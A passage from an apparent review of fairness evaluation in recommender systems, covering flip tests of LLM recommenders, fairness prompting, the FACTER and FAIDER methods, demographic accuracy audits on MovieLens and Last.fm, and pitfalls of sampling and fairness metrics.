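They did not compare women's lists with men's. They compared each group's lists with the neutral lists, which ChatGPT produced when the prompt mentioned no attribute. If $\overline{\text{sim}}(a)$ is the average similarity for group $a$, their main measure is

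$$\text{SNSR} = \max_a \overline{\text{sim}}(a) - \min_a \overline{\text{sim}}(a)$$

For films, the Jaccard index between a group's list and the neutral list was 0.55 for one gender and 0.46 for the other, or roughly 14 and 13 shared films out of 20. The gap was wider for race, where the highest index was 0.49 and the lowest was 0.33. For songs, the two genders were almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.76.

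The measure takes the neutral list as evidence of which users the model recommends for by default. If that list resembles the one for Americans more than the one for Africans, an African user who doesn't mention a continent may get recommendations better suited to Americans. This reasoning assumes that the list for "an African fan" suits African users better than the neutral list does. Zhang and colleagues could not test this assumption or measure an accuracy gap, because their users were imaginary and had no held-out items.

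The measure can also miss large differences between groups. Suppose half of the films on the neutral list also appear on the women's list and the other half on the men's. Both groups' lists are then equally similar to the neutral list, so SNSR is zero even if the women's and men's lists have no films in common.

### Personalisation or stereotype

Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024), in *CFaiRLLM*, object that a changed list may just be personalisation. They propose checking whether the list with the attribute matches the user's known preferences as well as the neutral list does. This measures the change in accuracy instead of the change in the list.

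In their example, a user likes comedies and action films from 1977 to 1998. Telling the model that the user is female changes most of the list, but the new list contains two films the user is known to like, as many as the neutral list. They call this fair, although FaiRLLM would rate the system as less fair because of the change. When the prompt says that the user is a female teenager, the list stays close to the neutral one, so comparing the lists alone would suggest little was wrong. But they call this result unfair because the list contains none of the films the user is known to like.

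The objection is sound, but average accuracy does not fully separate personalisation from stereotyping. Suppose 100 women and 100 men have the same history, and 30 of the women and 90 of the men prefer an action film to a romance. A system that uses only the history recommends action to everyone and is right for 30% of the women. If it also uses gender, it recommends romance to the women and is right for 70% of them, but the 30 who wanted action now get a romance because of what other women like.

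### How much the lists change

In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) ran the test on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, FAIRGAP, covers six open-weight models and real user histories of films, books and computer games. The prompts in each pair differ only in the user's stated gender (woman or man), age (20s or 50s) or race (white or Black). Each model recommends ten items.

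To measure the list change, they compare the first item on each list, then the first two, and so on up to all ten. If $A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ items that the lists have in common, the measure is, in effect,

$$\text{List change} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{10} 0.9^{\,d-1} A_d}{\sum_{d=1}^{10} 0.9^{\,d-1}}$$

The measure is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The formula printed in the paper is scaled differently and would give identical lists 0.35, but some reported values are as low as 0.07. The table gives averages over the six models.

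| | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Books | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Games | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

These changes are large, but some may have little to do with gender, age or race. Language models can respond differently to almost any rewording, and Lu and colleagues do not report how much the lists change when the prompts differ in an irrelevant detail, such as whether the user is left-handed. If that detail changed the film lists by 0.40, most of the 0.45 change for gender would reflect the model's general sensitivity to rewording.

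Their other results give some idea of how much wording matters. One model's film lists changed by 0.62 between users described as in their 20s and in their 50s, but by 0.47 between "a 25-year-old" and "a 55-year-old". One model's game lists changed by only 0.07 for race, compared with 0.31 for gender and 0.51 for age. That model's list does not change much every time a word changes, so the model seems to respond to what the words mean.

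FAIRGAP measures how well a list matches the genres in the user's history, not accuracy on held-out items. A list can match those genres without containing anything the user would enjoy. When the stated gender changed, Llama-8B's film lists changed by 0.29, but their genre match differed by only 0.03 on average. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 0.72 and 0.24. The difference in genre match is an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether women or men got the better match.

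### Changes inside the model

Lu and colleagues also measured how much the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it reads the prompt, shifted when the stated attribute changed. Across users, the size of this shift was only weakly correlated with how much the recommendation list changed. The correlation averaged about 0.1 over 54 combinations of model, dataset and attribute, and never exceeded 0.38.

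Some users' lists therefore stayed nearly the same although the hidden states changed a lot. Lu and colleagues call this "silent internal bias", but the name assumes too much, because a model that reads the prompt has to represent "woman" differently from "man", and the difference harms nobody if it does not affect the recommendations. The measurement is also fragile, since for one model the correlation for gender ranged from −0.24 to 0.18 depending on which hidden states the researchers used.

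Their attempt to remove gender from the hidden states is more informative. At each of five layers, they found the direction from the average state for men to the average state for women, and removed it much as Cui and colleagues did. In the three cases they measured, the internal change fell by 40% to 87%, but the list change grew every time. In the most extreme case, it rose from 0.36 to 0.76. So even if a causal method passes the classifier check described earlier, women and men with the same history may still get different lists. The intervention may also have disrupted the model in ways unrelated to gender. Removing a random direction for comparison could have revealed this.

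### Asking the model to be fair

Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, tested whether an instruction in the prompt can reduce the influence of gender and age. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 300 users from a job site and 300 from a news site. Each prompt listed ten items from the user's history and asked for five suitable job titles or news headlines. One version referred to the person as "this user", and the others used "her", "him" or "them", or a role that suggests an age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen".

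They then added one of three instructions. The first told the model that it was an unbiased recommender. The second told it to reflect on possible biases and be fair to every group. The third was like the second but named the attribute (gender or age).

The largest reported improvement in fairness, 74%, came from one model's job recommendations for different ages, where the standard deviation of the groups' similarity to the neutral list fell from 0.208 to 0.054. For gender, the instructions usually made job recommendations less fair. The difference between pronouns, measured by SNSR with the Jaccard index, grew in seven of nine combinations of model and instruction. With Gemma 2, it rose from 0.06 to between 0.17 and 0.18.

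The weakness of SNSR also appeared in practice. Rotar and colleagues point out that, for age and news, the lists for every age group had almost nothing in common with the neutral list. Because all the groups were equally dissimilar from it, the scores were close to zero, which should mean almost perfect fairness.

Gemma 2's news lists still fitted the users about as well as before. Without an added instruction, its accuracy was 0.60 for the neutral prompt and between 0.58 and 0.60 for the six ages. Accuracy compares news categories, whereas the Jaccard index compares exact headlines, so a list can have high accuracy and a low Jaccard index. Accuracy fell more for the other two models, from 0.61 to as low as 0.51 for LLaMa 3.1 and from 0.58 to as low as 0.46 for Mistral.

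These drops do not measure accuracy gaps between young and old readers, because the same 300 people appear under every label and the researchers did not know their real ages. If a student is labelled a senior citizen, the recommendations may get worse just because the label is false.

Naming gender in the instruction sometimes increased the influence on recommendations that the instruction was meant to neutralise. With "her" in the prompt, the models recommended more news about women's sports and women's achievements, while the lists for "him" and "them" hardly changed.

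### Correcting recommendations automatically

Operators who cannot retrain a model can still monitor what it recommends. FACTER, which Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram introduced in 2025, gives each recommendation a score that rises with its prediction error and with its distance from what similar users in other groups received. A score above a threshold counts as a violation. If the same kind of violation recurs, FACTER adds a warning to the prompt, for example against recommending romance to a user because she is a woman.

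In *Reproducing FACTER*, Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system and got very different results. The table compares their figures for MovieLens with the original ones. The list change is the average distance between numerical representations of the content of the lists recommended before and after the stated attributes change.

| | Original, without FACTER | Original, with FACTER | Reproduction, without | Reproduction, with |
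|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@10 | 0.458 | 0.445 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| List change | 0.742 | 0.591 | 0.667 | 0.702 |
| Violations | 112 | 5 | 43 | 9 or 35 |

In the reproduction, FACTER made the lists depend more on the stated attributes, and it did so with all three language models tested. The number of violations depends on the threshold. After each violation with score $S_t$, FACTER changes its threshold $Q_t$ to

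$$Q_{t+1} = 0.95\,Q_t + 0.05\,S_t$$

A violation is a score above the threshold, so each one raises the threshold and makes later scores less likely to count as violations. There were 9 violations with this moving threshold but 35 with a fixed one, not far below the 43 without FACTER. Over three rounds, the average score of the violating recommendations rose from 1.49 to 1.70, so the warnings did not appear to be working.

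The very low accuracy in the reproduction makes it hard to say what went wrong. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues had to guess several details that the original paper and code left unclear, including which later films counted as relevant, and they do not claim to have refuted the original. But they tried an easier task, in which the model ranked 40 candidate films that included the relevant ones. NDCG rose to 0.466 without FACTER and 0.438 with it, and the lists again changed slightly more with FACTER (0.553 compared with 0.533).

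Both studies also used data on Amazon customers, to whom the researchers had randomly assigned a gender, age and occupation. A flip test still gives a result on such data. But customers randomly labelled as women or men have no systematic difference in taste, so these data cannot show whether a system serves real women worse.

Wu and He (2026), in *FAIDER*, intervene earlier, while the system is building the list. For each slot, their system picks the candidate item $c$ with the highest value of

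$$\log p(c) - \lambda\,\Delta(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability the language model gives the item, and $\Delta(c)$ is the largest distance between the list with $c$ added and reference items from similar users of the other gender. The penalty $\lambda$ rises when a finished list exceeds a fixed threshold and falls slightly when it does not. A stricter version excludes every item that would take the list over the threshold.

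On MovieLens with a Llama model, the penalty reduced the list change from 0.70 to 0.24 and NDCG@10 only from 0.402 to 0.397. The stricter version reduced the list change only to 0.40. Wu and He explain that their rule does not directly optimise what the flip test measures. The rule compares a user with other people, whereas the test compares the user with themselves under a different label. If similar men like westerns and similar women like romances, the rule moves the user's list towards westerns when they are labelled as a woman and towards romances when they are labelled as a man, so both lists may satisfy the rule and still be very different.

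The comparison with FACTER needs care. All 18 figures that Wu and He report for earlier methods on the model Qwen3-8B exactly match those that Miró López-Feliu and colleagues quote from the original FACTER paper. This suggests that the figures came from that paper and not from new tests on Qwen3-8B. The figures for the Llama model do not match in this way. In all the experiments, the system chose from a supplied set of candidates, which is easier than proposing items itself.

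### Accuracy with users' real attributes in the prompt

Researchers need real users with known attributes and held-out items to find an accuracy gap. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela and colleagues used such data to test four language models with and without three of each user's real attributes in the prompt. They did not change the attributes' values or compare the recommendation lists, so their results show how including the attributes affects accuracy but not how much it changes what users see.

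They conclude that including the attributes generally made little difference to accuracy or fairness, but their results for music are more mixed. The table covers 16,611 listeners in 29 groups defined by gender, age and continent. Its last two columns give the average NDCG@10 in the worst-served quarter of the groups.

| Model | All users, without attributes | All users, with | Worst groups, without | Worst groups, with |
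|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.462 | 0.463 | 0.240 | 0.273 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.406 | 0.415 | 0.264 | 0.265 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.310 | 0.208 | 0.107 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.241 | 0.198 | 0.090 | 0.043 |

The attributes slightly improved accuracy in the two more accurate models, including for their worst-served groups. In the other two models, they lowered accuracy overall and roughly halved it for the worst-served groups. Rampisela and colleagues mention only Ministral as an exception, and suggest its relatively high gender bias as a possible reason. For job recommendations, accuracy fell in all four models, but these differences could be due to chance because so few lists contained a relevant job. In one model, the number of users who were recommended at least one relevant job fell from about 28 to 17 out of 523.

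The accuracy gap was already large when prompts didn't state users' gender or age. Even the best model had an average NDCG of 0.24 in the worst-served groups, compared with 0.46 for all users. Some of the groups are tiny, which exaggerates such differences. A flip test could not have detected this gap because it works by changing a stated attribute, and these prompts stated none.

### Can gender change while everything else stays the same?

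Some philosophers and legal scholars doubt that the comparison behind such tests makes sense. *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) criticises causal models that treat sex as one variable among others. Such models assume modularity, which means that one part can be changed without altering the relations between the others. On this assumption, sex is a bare trait that causes separate things, such as which subjects a person studies or how others treat them.

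Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. In chess, moving diagonally is part of being a bishop, not an effect of it, so it makes no sense to ask how a piece would fare if it became a rook but kept moving like a bishop. Similarly, if certain expectations and restrictions are part of being a woman in a given society, someone who imagines them all removed is no longer asking about women.

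Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. To judge what would have happened if someone had been of another race, one has to know what race is and what changing it would involve. They argue that social categories often do not allow such a change, and that counterfactual methods can depend on an incoherent view of what these categories are.

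For recommenders, this objection casts doubt on whether a flip test compares a woman with the man she would have been. Her history may include films that friends recommended and jobs that a platform showed her because she was a woman. The test changes her gender but keeps that history, so it compares her with a man whose history was shaped by being treated as a woman. The same history can also mean different things for women and men, as missing clicks did on the job platform that hid engineering jobs from most women.

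The flip test changes a word in a prompt, so it does not require changing anyone's gender. The researcher can observe the recommendations for both prompts instead of having to imagine one of the lists. Researchers test employers in a similar way by sending out identical CVs under different names. They need to know only whether the employer reacts to the name, not who the applicant would have been as a member of another race. The flip test detects whether a recommender directly uses a signal of gender, which is easier to verify than counterfactual fairness because counterfactual fairness depends on a causal model that even an experiment may not confirm.

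This reply succeeds, but it greatly narrows the test's conclusion. Wu and He accept that editing an attribute does not produce a counterfactual in the sense of Kusner and colleagues, and that similar lists need not benefit users equally. A result also applies only to the signal that the researchers changed, because adding "The user is a woman" may leave a model's recommendations unchanged while a name or a pronoun still alters them.

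The social meaning of gender also matters in judging the result. Few people would call it discrimination if a list changed because the prompt said the user was left-handed, even if the change were as large as the one for gender. Two changes of the same size can also differ morally. Replacing one thriller with another is harmless, but replacing an engineering job with a worse-paid one because the applicant is a woman is not. Both replacements have the same effect on a similarity score, so someone has to look at which items changed.

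### What a pass and a failure show

If a recommender passes, the signals tested had little direct influence on its lists, at least for the histories and wording used. An operator can guarantee a pass for stated gender by deleting it from every prompt. The model can still infer gender from the history, as Deldjoo and Di Noia point out, and give women less accurate recommendations. A pass also doesn't show whether different lists for women and men are fair. The perfect system for job advertisements in the previous section passes the test while showing engineering jobs to twice as many men as women.

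If a recommender fails the flip test, and its lists change more than they do after an irrelevant rewording, the stated attribute directly influences what people see. Formal equality of opportunity forbids this kind of influence, so for jobs, housing or credit a failure is good evidence of unfair treatment, and the operator should have to justify it. The operator could have a good justification if the system fails because it corrects an earlier injustice. On the platform that hid engineering jobs from women, for example, a system might recommend those jobs to women who haven't clicked on any but not to men who haven't, because those women are more likely to be interested.

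For films and music, a list that changes with the user's stated gender or age is much weaker evidence of unfairness. Some users mention their age or gender because they want recommendations that reflect it, and a list that ignored it would disregard that request. Comparing the two lists also can't show whether the change serves a user worse, because that depends on what they wanted to watch or hear.

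## Whether measured accuracy gaps are real

Researchers have repeatedly found that recommenders score higher for men than for women, and higher for some age groups than for others. The scores come from held-out histories, which record only part of what people want. A group can therefore score lower even if its recommendations suit its members just as well. A score can also overstate how well a group is served.

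### Audits by gender, age and country

*All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?* (Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known audit. The team ran collaborative filtering algorithms on MovieLens and on data from the music service Last.fm, and found differences in accuracy between demographic groups in both datasets. Larger groups sometimes got more accurate recommendations, but not always, so a group's small size is not enough to explain its low accuracy.

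Two members of the team, Ekstrand and Pera (2017), had already compared several standard algorithms on the same services in *The Demographics of Cool*. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average over users of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item. Several algorithms were moderately more accurate for the largest groups. Most users of both services were men, and the largest age groups were 25 to 34 on MovieLens and 18 to 24 on Last.fm. On Last.fm, one method worked better for some age groups when it used the number of plays, and for others when it used only whether a person had played an artist. An operator who picks the version with the best overall average is therefore mostly picking for the largest group.

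Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2022), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, repeated the 2018 audit with a different matrix factorisation method. They used 6,040 MovieLens users and a Last.fm dataset of about 359,000 listeners, from which they removed anyone with 40 or fewer artists. They hid a fifth of each test user's items and had the model recommend 1,000. To compare groups, they ranked all users by score and used the Kruskal-Wallis test to check whether some groups ranked higher than chance would explain.

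The 2018 audit found significant differences by gender on MovieLens and by age on Last.fm. Neophytou and colleagues found significant differences by both gender and age on both datasets, with higher NDCG for men than for women. On Last.fm, NDCG fell steadily with age when they divided listeners into age groups of about equal size. NDCG was also higher for listeners from countries with many users in the data, but it did not rise in the same way with a country's income per head. As a check, they grouped users by the last digit of their ID number and found no significant differences.

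The gender gap was significant for NDCG on both datasets but not for MRR on either. MRR depends only on the first relevant item, whereas NDCG also counts relevant items far down a list of 1,000 recommendations, so some of the gap may come from items that hardly anyone would scroll down to.

As shown earlier, NDCG favors users with long histories in random lists of ten recommendations. It also favors them in lists of 1,000. If a system ranked about 4,000 films at random, the expected NDCG would be 0.05 for a user with 4 hidden films and 0.11 for a user with 40.

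### How large the gender gap is

With tens of thousands of listeners, even a trivial accuracy gap can be statistically significant, so significance does not show that a gap is large. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026), which studies how an attacker could widen accuracy gaps, gives figures for two neural recommenders before any attack.

| | Men | Women | Gap, as a share of men's score |
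|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, NDCG | 6.06% | 5.87% | 3% |
| MovieLens, precision | 2.02% | 1.81% | 10% |
| Last.fm, NDCG | 24.64% | 24.44% | 1% |
| Last.fm, precision | 10.85% | 9.06% | 16% |

The substantial precision gaps probably arise because men had more held-out items. Recall can be calculated from the paper's precision and F1 scores, if F1 was computed from the groups' average precision and recall. On MovieLens, recall comes to between 12% and 13% for both genders. On Last.fm, it is 30.9% for men and 31.4% for women, so the recommender found a slightly larger share of the women's held-out artists.

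The NDCG gap on MovieLens could be due to chance. *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019) reports 1,708 women and 4,330 men in the larger of the MovieLens collections that record gender. With that many users, a gap of 0.19 points exceeds twice its standard error only if the standard deviation of individual users' scores is below about 3.3 points, which is unlikely when the average is 6% and many users get no relevant film.

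Malitesta and colleagues found NDCG gaps more than ten times as large for the two models compared earlier. The gender gap on MovieLens therefore depends on the model and the measure, so an auditor who reports one needs to name both.

### Usage and popular tastes

Neophytou and colleagues also trained a model to predict each user's NDCG from age, gender, country, usage (the number of plays or rated films) and the popularity of the user's items. They measured popularity with a metric they invented, the pop-index, which is the largest number $p$ such that $p$% of a user's items have each attracted at least $p$% of the other users. Usage was the best predictor on both datasets, followed by the pop-index. Age came next, ahead of gender.

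Usage and taste differ between groups, as their figures for Last.fm show:

| Listeners | In the top two of seven usage levels | In the eighth pop-index level or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 31% | 54% |
| Women | 24% | 62% |
| Aged 18 or under | 32% | 62% |
| Aged 34 or over | 20% | 44% |

Lower usage may help to explain why women and older listeners get less accurate recommendations. Popularity may help to explain the age gap, but it explains the gender gap poorly, because women on Last.fm have more mainstream tastes than men. Last.fm listeners with very mainstream or very unusual tastes also got more accurate recommendations than those in between, whereas on MovieLens accuracy rose with popularity.

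Longer histories do not account for the whole gender gap on MovieLens. An analysis notebook from Boise State University, where Ekstrand and Pera worked, first predicts each user's NDCG from $n$, the number of films in the user's training history:

$$\sqrt{\text{NDCG}} = a + b \log_{10} n$$

It then subtracts the prediction from the actual score. After this correction, men still had higher accuracy than women, and the differences between age groups remained. The correction probably understates the remaining gender gap, because the line was fitted to men and women together and so attributes part of any gender difference to history length.

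A shortage of training examples from women does not seem to explain the gender gap either. In *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, Goksu, Yilmaz and Gunduz Oguducu (2026) trained a language model to recommend MovieLens films and balanced the groups in its training data. Balancing by age narrowed some accuracy gaps with little loss of accuracy. Balancing by gender made recommendations less accurate and did not improve any of the gender measures. The study tested one model on one dataset, but balancing should have helped if the small number of women were the main cause.

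Correcting for usage can also hide real harm. If women use a service less because it recommends worse music to them, comparing only equally active men and women removes part of the gap. Neophytou and colleagues warn of a cycle in which a small accuracy gap drives some people away, leaving the system with less data on their group and widening the gap. They also cite research on search engines which found that dissatisfied people may keep using a service only for easy requests, which makes their measured satisfaction misleadingly high. People who have left do not appear in the data.

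### Wanted items that the data do not contain

If a recommender suggests a film that a user would love but has never rated, the suggestion counts as a mistake in the test. People are more likely to have come across popular films, so this should happen more often to users with unusual tastes.

Suppose every user would enjoy 20 films, of which 16 are popular and 4 obscure for mainstream users, and 4 are popular and 16 obscure for niche users. A film that a user would enjoy appears in the held-out data with probability 0.5 if popular and 0.1 if obscure. Recommender A gives each user a list of ten films, 8 of which the user would enjoy, split between popular and obscure in proportion to the user's taste. Recommender B recommends half of the popular films each user would enjoy and none of the obscure ones.

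| | Mainstream users | Niche users |
|---|---|---|
| A: true precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A: measured precision | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| B: true recall | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B: measured recall | 0.48 | 0.28 |

Incomplete test data can create an accuracy gap between groups or hide one. Recommender A serves both groups equally well, yet its measured precision is more than twice as high for mainstream users. Recommender B finds four times as many of the films that mainstream users would enjoy as it does for the other group, but the difference in measured recall is much smaller because most of the obscure films it misses are also absent from the test data.

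Ekstrand and Pera tried to neutralise the effect of popularity by choosing the test data item by item instead of user by user. Several of the smaller groups, especially age groups, now had substantially higher accuracy than the larger ones. They did not claim to know which test was closer to users' actual experience.

Researchers can also look for unequal treatment by comparing the popularity of the items in a user's history with that of the items on their recommendation list. This requires no held-out data, so it avoids the problem of missing relevant items. In the 2019 MovieLens study, every algorithm but one pushed women's lists further towards popular films than men's. Most MovieLens users are men, so the popular films are largely those that men have watched. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (2021) found that most of the recommenders it tested on Last.fm data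 also intensified popularity bias for women. These results are fairly good evidence that some systems fit women's tastes less closely, though a woman may still enjoy a popular film.

### Ranking against a sample of items

To save computing time, many researchers do not rank the whole catalogue. They rank a user's hidden items against a small random sample, often 100 items that the user has not chosen. If a user has $R$ hidden items, a random ranking then fills any given slot correctly with probability

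$$\frac{R}{100+R}$$

This is 1% for a user with one hidden item and 9% for a user with ten, so active users have an advantage before anyone trains a model. The table gives the expected scores of a random list of ten, with a catalogue of 4,000 items for comparison.

| | Sample, $R=1$ | Sample, $R=10$ | Full catalogue, $R=1$ | Full catalogue, $R=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision@10 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 0.03% | 0.25% |
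| NDCG@10 | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.11% | 0.25% |
| Recall@10 | 9.9% | 9.1% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Active users have an advantage in precision and NDCG even with the full catalogue, but it is only a fraction of a percentage point. Sampling raises it to 8 points of precision and almost 5 points of NDCG. Li, Chen and colleagues also used sampling when they found a gap of 0.28 in NDCG between active and other grocery shoppers. That gap is probably too large for sampling alone to explain, but its size would probably be different with a full catalogue.

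Sampling can even reverse which group appears better served. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) points out that sampling makes it easier for a hidden item to move up the list, since most of the items that would have beaten it are not in the sample. Suppose a model ranks the hidden item $r$th among all $N$ items. Counting the possible samples of $S$ other items gives the probability that it reaches the top K:

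$$\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \binom{r-1}{i}\binom{N-r}{S-i} \Big/ \binom{N-1}{S}$$

In a hypothetical catalogue of 4,000 films, one film is hidden for each user. The model ranks this film 200th for every man, 5th for half the women and 1,000th for the other half. If each user is shown the top ten films from the full catalogue, half the women and none of the men see their hidden film. If the hidden film is ranked against only 100 random films, it reaches the top ten for 97% of the men and still only 50% of the women.

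More samples would not correct this. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) recounts Rendle and Krichene's argument that sampled measures are inconsistent with full-catalogue measures even in expectation. Some researchers make the test harder by sampling popular items more often, as in the original tests of BERT4Rec, a widely used neural recommender. But *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) warns that sampled measures can still lead to wrong comparisons between models. Sampling popular items probably also adds a distortion to comparisons between groups, because models tend to score popular items highly, so an obscure hidden item has more trouble outranking them than a popular one does.

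### Different tests and different averages

Choices like these have already produced a false disagreement about popularity bias. Three teams asked whether recommenders push users with niche tastes towards popular items more than they push other users. The teams studying films and books found that they do, while the team studying music found no clear difference. The later teams suggested that differences between the datasets might explain the conflicting results.

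Daniil, Cuper and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, reran the studies with the datasets, algorithms, user groups and evaluation strategies in new combinations. All four affected the results, but much of the disagreement between the studies came from the evaluation strategy, which includes which items the system may recommend during the test. The same algorithm, trained on the same data, could show popularity bias under one strategy and none under another. Likewise, two audits of the same recommender may report different accuracy gaps because they used different evaluation strategies.

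A single test can support opposite conclusions, depending on how researchers average the results. *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness* (Prost, Packer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two users and two groups of items, blue and orange. Each user sees the relevant blue items above the relevant orange ones. But averaged over both users, the relevant orange items are at position 4.3 and the relevant blue items at 4.7, so orange seems to do better. This happens because most of the blue items are relevant to a casual user, for whom the system ranks all relevant items low. Prost and colleagues found the same conflict in a real recommender.

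Their study concerns fairness to providers, but the same reversal can happen with groups of users:

| | NDCG, women | NDCG, men | Share of women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 0.50 | 0.48 | 30% | 60% |
| Other users | 0.30 | 0.28 | 70% | 40% |
| All | 0.36 | 0.40 | | |

Women get more accurate recommendations than men at both levels of activity but less accurate ones overall. Both comparisons are correct. The overall gap describes what women receive as a group, and the comparison within levels suggests that the system predicts their tastes at least as well as men's. An operator who wants to improve women's recommendations should therefore look at how the system serves people with short histories.

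### Scores that look fairer than they are

Researchers often reduce the accuracy measured for each group to one fairness score. Rampisela examined many such measures and found that some fail on ordinary data. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) summarises the problems. Some measures divide by zero and return no score. Some can never reach the values meant to indicate perfect fairness or unfairness. Others stay close to the "fair" end of the scale whatever the system does.

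Suppose a measure is meant to run from 0 (fair) to 1 (unfair) but can only take values from 0.3 to 0.6. A score of 0.5 then looks moderate, although it is two thirds of the way from the best achievable score to the worst. Rampisela and colleagues rescale the scores so that the best and worst achievable results become 0 and 1.

Much of this work is about fairness to individual items, but the same problems affect comparisons between groups of users. With two groups, the Gini index cannot exceed 0.5. If accuracy is 0.10 for men and 0.05 for women, the index is only 0.17, although the system is twice as accurate for men. If neither group gets any relevant items, the index is undefined. Publishing each group's accuracy avoids most of these problems, as well as the problem with plain differences when accuracy is low. Readers can then calculate whatever measures they need.

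### Small groups and uncertain labels

Dividing users by several attributes at once can reveal groups that a comparison of men and women would miss, but the groups quickly become too small to measure. In one of the job-recommendation tests described earlier, about 5% of users got a relevant job. If everyone had that same chance, a group of seven, the median size, would score zero 70% of the time. The zeros for the worst-off groups are therefore not evidence that the system treated any group worse than another.

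The demographic labels are also incomplete. Both main datasets record gender only as male or female, so the audits cannot measure how well recommenders serve non-binary people. Neophytou and colleagues note that they do not mean to suggest gender is binary. On Last.fm, 9% of listeners gave no gender and 20% gave no age, and they were left out of the significance tests. These listeners used the service less than the others, so they may well be among those it serves worst. Ungruh (2025) describes children as another group that researchers often overlook.

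Because people are reluctant to reveal sensitive attributes, some researchers group users by activity instead. *Evaluating and Addressing Fairness Across User Groups in Negative Sampling* (2023) argues that its findings should hold for other groupings too, because demographic groups differ in activity. But if men still get more accurate recommendations after correcting for the length of users' histories, as in the Boise State analysis, grouping by activity will miss part of the gender gap.

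Researchers can also guess the attribute, but random errors in the guesses make a gap look smaller. If 28% of users are women, as on MovieLens, and the guess is wrong for one in five people of each gender, only 61% of those labelled as women are women. The measured gap is then about half the true one. Non-random errors can distort the gap more. A model that guesses gender from viewing histories will label a woman who mostly watches what men watch as a man. If the recommender serves such women badly, their low scores reduce the men's average, and the gap may shrink further or change direction.

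### Which findings hold up

There is solid evidence that accuracy differs between demographic groups in standard offline tests. Two teams found this with different algorithms, and the age gap on Last.fm appeared with three ways of dividing the ages and three measures of accuracy. It is much less certain that older listeners are served worse, because Ekstrand and Pera's popularity-neutral test favoured several of the smaller age groups.

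There is reasonable evidence that some recommenders serve women on MovieLens slightly worse than men. The gap remained after a correction for women's shorter histories, and the shift towards popular films in their recommendations also suggests worse service, without relying on held-out data. But estimates of the gap vary more than tenfold between models, and the smallest are hard to distinguish from zero. Gaps between active and inactive users are often larger, but the usual measures exaggerate them, particularly in tests with sampled items.

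More offline audits of the same two datasets are unlikely to settle these questions, because the same data would be missing. A platform could instead show some users randomly chosen items and record which ones they like. Obscure items would then have the same chance of appearing in the data as popular ones, for both women and men. Researchers already use such experiments to correct for biased records, but each user typically responds to only one or a few items. Measuring a small gap therefore requires a great many users, most of whom see something they did not want.

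## Whether gaps can be closed, and at whose cost

The accuracy gap between two groups can narrow even when recommendations get worse for one or both of them. If a system has an NDCG of 0.40 for men and 0.30 for women, the operator could close the gap by raising the women's score to 0.40, lowering the men's to 0.30, or lowering both to 0.10. Readers need each group's accuracy before and after to judge a method, but researchers often publish only the average and the gap.

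### Re-ranking the lists of Amazon customers

Li and colleagues designed their re-ranking method for the gap between active and other Amazon customers described earlier. It leaves the trained recommender alone and changes only its output. For each user $i$, the recommender supplies $N$ candidate items with scores $S_{ij}$, and a program picks $K$ of them. With $W_{ij}=1$ if item $j$ makes the final list and 0 otherwise, the program solves

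$$\max_W \sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{N} W_{ij} S_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{UGF}(W) < \varepsilon, \quad \sum_{j} W_{ij} = K$$

Without the limit on UGF (the gap in average list quality between the two groups), the best solution is each user's $K$ highest-scoring items. Meeting the limit means replacing some of these with lower-scoring items until the groups' average F1@10 differs by less than $\varepsilon$. The limit also makes each user's best list depend on the others' lists, so the problem is hard to solve exactly. Li and colleagues therefore used fast heuristics that may miss the best solution.

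They ranked customers by number of purchases, by total spending, and by the price of their most expensive purchase, and counted the top 5% in each ranking as advantaged. The table shows the results for NeuMF, a neural recommender, on grocery data with customers grouped by number of purchases.

| | Active customers | Other customers | Gap | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG@10 before | 68.3% | 36.1% | 32.2 | 38.9% |
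| NDCG@10 after | 50.0% | 39.2% | 10.9 | 40.1% |
| F1@10 before | 36.0% | 12.5% | 23.5 | 14.5% |
| F1@10 after | 20.8% | 15.0% | 5.8 | 15.5% |

Active customers lost 18 points of NDCG and the others gained 3. The overall average still rose, because active customers made up only about 8.5% of those tested. (That share follows from the averages. It exceeds 5% probably because some customers with few purchases had none in the test data.)

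The trade-off was worse when Li and colleagues grouped customers by their most expensive purchase. NDCG fell from 51.5% to 38.8% for the advantaged group and rose from 38.1% to 39.0% for everyone else, so the advantaged group ended up slightly behind.

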